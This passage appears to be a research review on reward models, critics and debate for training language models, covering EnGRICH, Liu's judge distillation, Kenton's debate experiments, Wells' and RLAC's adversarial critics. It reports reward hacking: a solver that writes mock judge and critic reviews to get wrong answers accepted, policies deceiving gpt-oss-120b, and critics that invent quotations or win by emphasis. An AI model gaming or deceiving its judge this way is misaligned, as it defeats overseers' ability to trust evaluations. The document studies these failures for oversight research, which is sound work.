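Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human critiques in place of Gemini's explanations. One model learns from 12,000 human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of two answers should cover. Another checks which points the reward model's critique states correctly, omits or gets wrong. The reward for a correct verdict then increases with

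2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of correct, omitted and wrong points. A critique with three correct points, one omission and one error scores 0.67. If every attempt reaches the wrong verdict, the reward model revises one of them using the list of points, without being told which answer is better. This gives GRPO something to learn from in a group that would otherwise have no signal.

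The researchers trained policies for 100 steps with several reward models, all of which write critiques. They tested the policies on IFEval, which is a better gold measure than another judge because programs check whether each answer follows instructions. The policy's score fell from 84.8% to 83.7% with a reward model trained on verdicts and rose to 87.1% with EnGRICH. However, 100 steps are probably too few to show when over-optimization would begin.

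Accuracy also depended on how the reward model used the critiques. Li and colleagues repeated the method of Wang and colleagues, which rewards judges for matching human critiques. Compared with verdict-only training, it raised average accuracy by 0.3 points with one starting model and lowered it by 0.2 points with another. EnGRICH raised accuracy by about three points with both, although its designers may have tuned it more carefully than the older method.

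### When the student shares its teacher's weaknesses

Liu and colleagues varied the judges' reasoning and what the judges learned from. They used gpt-oss-120b as both the judges' teacher and the gold standard. In the table, an agreement of 100 means that the judge and gpt-oss-120b always give the same score.

| Judge | Reasons before scoring | Learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | Agreement | Gold score late in training |
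|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores only | No | No | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, scores only, with rubrics | No | No | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reinforcement learning on scores | Yes | No | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, imitation and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 89.3 | Rose |

The third judge, a kind that Ye and Benton's experiment did not include, reasoned in text but learned only from scores. Policies exploited it much as they exploited the judges that did not reason. Rubrics from gpt-oss-120b improved a judge's agreement but did not prevent policies from exploiting it. Agreement on a fixed test set again predicted gold scores poorly. The 4B judge in the fourth row had almost the lowest agreement but led to one of the highest gold scores.

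Judges trained on short explanations, averaging 43 tokens, were also exploited more than those trained on explanations of about 200 tokens. The best results came with explanations averaging 982 tokens. Because longer explanations contain more of the teacher's reasoning, this comparison also changes supervision and computation at the same time.

The policies earned their rising gold scores by deceiving gpt-oss-120b, so these results do not favor written supervision. Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against such outputs did not help, and the outputs also scored highly on a public benchmark that used a different judge. A judge trained on another model's reasoning may inherit that model's weaknesses, in which case a policy that learns to fool the judge also fools that model.

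This possibility weakens the main result for stories, where Opus 4.1 was used both to train the proxy and to measure the policy's progress. The recovered gap shows that Opus 4.1 scored the stories higher, but its scores alone cannot distinguish better stories from ones that exploit its preferences. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, gold scores rose most sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps, and several rounds of story training would also run that long.

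### Learning from a preferred answer

A reward model can also learn from text that contains no criticism. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, AAAI 2025) trains one on ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model learns to correct a rejected answer by writing the preferred one, and to copy an answer that is already preferred. The paper calls this language feedback, but the model never explains what was wrong.

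The method uses the corrected text to assign a reward to each token. If the policy writes `range(1, n)` and the reward model would write `range(1, n + 1)`, each token through `n` gets 1, and the closing bracket, the first token that differs, gets −1. After that, a token gets 0 if the reward model would have written it next and −1 otherwise.

The table shows results for a Llama 2 policy with 7 billion parameters. The length column comes from a dialogue summarization task, and the other columns come from a separate task with unsafe requests. A reward model from earlier work measured helpfulness, and GPT-4 judged safety by comparison with the policy before training.

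| Reward used in training | Summary length | Helpfulness | Wins on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | −2.65 | – |
| Ordinary reward model | 164.1 | −12.23 | 60% |
| New method, one total per answer | 144.2 | −8.22 | 64% |
| New method, reward for each token | 145.0 | −4.03 | 81% |

Training with the ordinary reward model made summaries longer, probably because the longer summary was preferred in 61% of the training pairs. It also led the policy to refuse unsafe requests instead of giving a safe and useful reply, and helpfulness fell sharply. The new method stopped summaries from growing longer, even when the researchers added its rewards into a single number. However, it preserved most of the helpfulness only when each token received a separate reward. With a smaller policy, using the single total barely reduced the loss of helpfulness.

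The summaries may be shorter because of the scoring rule. Once an answer departs from the reward model's version, further tokens can earn only 0 or −1, so writing more cannot raise the score. When Zhou and colleagues removed the positive rewards, the 7-billion-parameter policy produced empty answers 86% of the time. The shorter summaries therefore do not show that the reward model was better at judging length. However, GPT-4 preferred the new method's summaries to those from the ordinary reward model about 77% of the time, which suggests that they were not merely shorter.

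### An experiment that would separate the causes

A clearer test would train four proxies on the same stories and the same expert judgments:

| | Returns a score immediately | Reasons in text first |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns from scores alone** | The existing score-only proxy | Practices reasoning and earns a reward when its score matches the expert's |
| **Learns from written judgments** | Gives its score first and learns to write the critique afterward | The existing written-judgment proxy |

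The proxy at the bottom left learns from every word of the expert's critique but cannot use a critique of its own to work out the score. Liu and colleagues tested close equivalents of the other three. If written supervision makes a proxy robust, both proxies in the bottom row should withstand training for longer. If computation makes it robust, both proxies in the right-hand column should last longer. If only the existing written-judgment proxy holds up, a proxy needs critiques in both its training and its scoring.

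Each proxy would need its own training settings, since a number of passes over the data that suits text may be too many for scores. The policy should train for the same number of steps against each proxy, with at least five random seeds and on both tasks. The gold measure should come from people who did not help train the proxy, because a second language model might overrate the same outputs as the proxy. Repeating the test on programming problems would let hidden unit tests serve as the gold measure, but it would leave out the tasks for which developers most need a judge.

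## Adding a critic that argues against the answer

Developers can also leave the judge unchanged and have it read a critic's case against each solution before it votes, as Kenton and colleagues do. Researchers call this "debate". They usually choose a judge weaker than the solver and the critic, to mimic the position people would be in if they had to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

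The solver and the critic compete for a fixed reward. If six of the judge's eight votes favor the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. If a wrong answer would win all eight votes without a critic, an accurate critique that changes four of them leaves the solver and the critic with 0.5 each. An inaccurate critique that turns four votes against a correct answer also earns the critic 0.5, because the reward depends only on the votes.

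### Critics and judges before training

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested, without training any of the models, whether critiques help a judge. A solver answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. In the debate condition, a critic running on the same model as the solver also said whether it agreed and why. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognizing correct and wrong answers.

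| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critique instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points.

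The successful critics mainly reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. These are the errors that training would reinforce. Letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters in an earlier experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether a policy learns to give better answers.

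### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues tested this. Their policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, served as both solver and critic under different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those in AIME, a mathematics competition, and the researchers held out half for validation. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

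For each training problem, the procedure picks one of the two roles at random. If it picks the critic, the policy writes one solution and then several critiques of it, so differences in reward come from the critiques. If it picks the solver, the policy writes several solutions, each followed by one critique. In both roles, the policy can reason privately at any length, but the judge sees only the final texts. The researchers used the known answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded the policy for matching them.

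To detect exploitation, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. The table below uses invented data to show a judge's verdicts on 70 correct and 30 wrong answers.

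| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 6 | 0.64 |
| Solver exploits the judge | 68 | 24 | 0.29 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 20 | 1 | 0.28 |

The coefficient falls whichever player exploits the judge, whereas the solver's reward rises in one case and falls in the other.

Without a critic, the MCC declined steadily during training. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with rewards from checked answers. The critic therefore recovered

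(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the performance gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic really raised the peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The comparison also rests on four runs with a critic, three without and only one with checked answers.

What happened after the peak matters more than the two-point gain. Developers with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy is highest, so without a critic they would probably stop too early or too late and get less than 72.6%.

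### Fake verdicts and real gaps

Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem asks for the number of possible afternoon typing orders for a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The solver assumed that letter 9 always came first in the afternoon and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or, if k of the first seven letters remain, can type it at any of k + 1 points. The solver's text included mock reviews in which the critic found no flaws and the judge called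 the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the answer.

With a real critic, the mock reviews disappeared, although the solver still took shortcuts. The critic often pointed out steps the solver had skipped or failed to justify. In one case, the solver calculated the minimum of an expression by assuming a quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words why it could not, and the judge confirmed this and rejected the answer. The critic also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these objections rarely won a majority of the votes.

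The reward affected the models' behavior more than the prompt did. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. The same effect could be beneficial, since a solver told to give convincing wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

Exploits also carried over easily to new problems. The gap between training and validation rewards was much smaller with a judge than with checked answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable problems in a training set could affect the policy's behavior on many other problems.

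### Weaker judges and rebuttals

The researchers then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it replied and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further. With both, accuracy came close to the level reached with the stronger judge and a critic but no rebuttal.

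The rebuttal made no difference in preliminary runs with the stronger judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues. A rebuttal may therefore be useful mainly when the judge cannot check a critique. With the weakened judge, critics often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In debates with rebuttals, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, but the solver also answered in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct.

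### Critics trained on the true answers

The critic's reward stopped improving fairly early, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic could learn more. They kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, using the known answers in two ways. In the first, the critic earned a reward for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the second, it earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading the critique, but progress was slow.

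The policy could therefore recognize many errors but had difficulty convincing the judge of them. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy or that it seldom changed its verdict. The task also made the critic's work harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number. Pointing out the flaw did not prove the answer wrong, so the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

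### Word limits

The stable results depended on keeping critiques short. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer. The judge favored long texts, so the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed.

Limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic's reward fell in proportion to the number of words over it. Accuracy and training dynamics were similar at all three limits. At 150 words, however, the critic wrote more aggressively, used bold type and sometimes dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy remained stable.

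A short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. A hundred words are enough to point out that `count_to` omits n, but may be too few to explain why a long proof fails in one special case. The judge might then accept a flawed solution that a longer critique would have exposed. The experiments do not show how often this happened, because every stable run had a limit.

Kenton and colleagues can tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because they discard it after training and use only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whatever the facts. On this view, a false critique does no harm if the solver responds with correct answers and clearer reasoning. They were still disappointed by the critic's use of capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws, since a critic that wins by emphasis has less reason to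 look for real errors. They attribute part of the critic's advantage to going second, because it can adapt to the solution while the solver must prepare for any critique.

### Better answers from a less reliable judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and saw accuracy rise while the judge became less reliable. Their critics learned to use harsh, emotive language to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate. In a four-turn version, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct answers.

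| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the policy |
| Problems | Similar to AIME | Harder problems from MATH |
| Private reasoning | No stated limit | At most 768 tokens |
| Critiques | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Last turn | Critic, or solver when there is a rebuttal | Critic |
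| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer | Fell, most sharply with the weaker judge |

With the Llama judge, the solver's final accuracy fell between that of the judge-only baseline and that of training with checked answers. With the stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well. Each condition was run only once, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the judge-only prompts.

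Accuracy can rise even when the judge rejects most correct answers, because the optimizer compares answers with one another. Suppose two of four answers to a problem are correct, and the judge gives correct answers an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.4. The correct answers then have an advantage of 0.25. If a harsh critic lowers the rewards to 0.3 and 0.1, the advantage is still 0.1, so the policy still improves, but more slowly. Learning stops if the judge sides with the critic in every vote on every answer. In Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted runs, which collapsed, the judge's votes may have stopped favoring correct answers at all.

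Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of MATH, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning so that it had something left to learn. Easy problems encourage spurious critiques because, if 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 10% of the time. Short reasoning could also leave gaps in a correct solution and make a complaint about incompleteness more convincing.

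The length of the critiques may matter as much. A text of 768 tokens is several times as long as the 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed, and without a limit, the critics in their study exploited the judge on harder problems. Both studies therefore suggest that critics tend to exploit a judge unless something restrains them, but Wells and colleagues did not test how well short critiques prevent this. A direct comparison would use the same models and problems and vary only the word limit, the reasoning limit and who speaks last.

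### An external check on the critic

Another way to restrain a critic is to reward it only for finding real flaws. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, in which the critic identifies one specific flaw and an external validator checks it. If the flaw is real, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. An emphatic but false criticism that would have received 0.75 for winning six of eight votes receives 0 under this scheme.

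For programs, the critic must state its objection as an input on which the program should fail. The validator runs that input through the policy's program and a reference program. For the faulty `count_to`, the critic might submit `count_to(5)`. The reference program returns five numbers and the faulty one returns four, so the critic wins. The critic can't win by objecting to missing comments, because they don't affect the program's output.

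The method starts from the idea that an output is correct only if it meets every requirement:

reward(a) = minimum of R(a, c) over all requirements c

Here R(a, c) is 1 if output a meets requirement c and 0 if it does not. Checking every requirement takes a lot of work for a biography and is impossible for a program that accepts unlimited inputs. The critic therefore learns to pick the requirement most likely to fail, and the validator checks only that one. The method reduces the incentive for spurious critiques, but if the critic misses a flaw, the policy still receives a full reward for a faulty output.

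Biographies need an additional safeguard because a critic could win by attributing to the policy a false claim it never made, such as a wrong birthplace. The validator therefore first checks that the sentence the critic cites contains the claim, then compares the claim with Wikipedia. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies.

| Training method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Fact checks in training |
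|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Adversarial critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

Training with the critic used far fewer resources than checking every fact and gave slightly better results. However, the same fact-checking system provided both the training rewards and the final scores, so those scores would not show whether the policy had learned to exploit the checker's errors.

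On independent coding benchmarks, the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct rose from 55.1 to 56.6 after training with the critic, compared with 55.9 after training on the results of existing tests. Training with the critic used only 2,000 problems, while training on test results used about 22,000. The reference programs came from another copy of the same coding model, and the researchers kept only those that passed nearly all the existing tests. The gain is small, but it shows that critiques can help even when the validator is imperfect.

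Training also made the critic's tests better at exposing errors. One faulty program erased a drawing when it resized the canvas. The untrained critic proposed resizing an empty canvas, which could not expose the error. After training, it proposed enlarging a canvas that was already filled in.

### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments with a frozen critic. On code, the share of the critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% during training as the policy learned to avoid the errors the critic looked for. With a critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39%. The final HumanEval scores, 92.1% and 93.3%, differed by only two problems out of 164.

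The effect on what the policy writes is clearer in the biographies. With Qwen3-4B, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts (82.5% compared with 81.7%), partly because the policy wrote less. Each biography had 17.8 correct facts on average instead of 21.6, a loss that the share of correct facts doesn't measure.

Other evidence is mixed. Kenton and colleagues report that frozen critics did no better than a judge alone in preliminary runs. They also cite an experiment in which having a critic helped, but optimizing it by selecting the best of several critiques, as a substitute for training, added little. A fixed critic may be enough when the policy changes only slightly, but it may become less useful as the policy learns the critic's tendencies.

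### When the validator is another language model

The method depends on the validator's accuracy. When Wu and colleagues replaced the fact checker's verdicts with random ones, the policy was slightly less accurate after training than before. Tasks without a program or reference text to check against need another language model as the validator, so a false but persuasive critique could again be accepted.

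*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about people's intentions, feelings, humor and preferences, using a frozen language model as the validator. The table shows how many points Qwen3.5-9B's score changed after training.

| Source of the reward | Intentions | Feelings | Humor | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
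| Policy judges its own answers | +2.1 | +2.5 | −2.7 | +2.0 |
| Adversarial critic with model as validator | +1.5 | +2.3 | −1.2 | +10.6 |
| Tests comparing possible answers | +3.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +30.7 |

The adversarial critic was much better than self-judgment on preferences but slightly worse on intentions and feelings, and training with it made the policy worse at recognizing humor. Ong and colleagues designed the method in the last row, which breaks the question into smaller ones. For example, if "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, a frozen copy of the original model writes several tests to distinguish the two, such as whether the speaker's tone matches the words. It then checks each test against the recording and can abstain if the evidence is insufficient. The answer with the most support receives the reward.

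This method did best on all four tasks even though its validator was no stronger than the original policy. Its designers may have tuned it more carefully than the alternatives, but the results suggest that a language model can be a useful validator if each claim is narrow and it is given the evidence. Similarly, a critic of a short story could point to two passages that contradict each other, but the judge would still have to decide whether the ending is moving.
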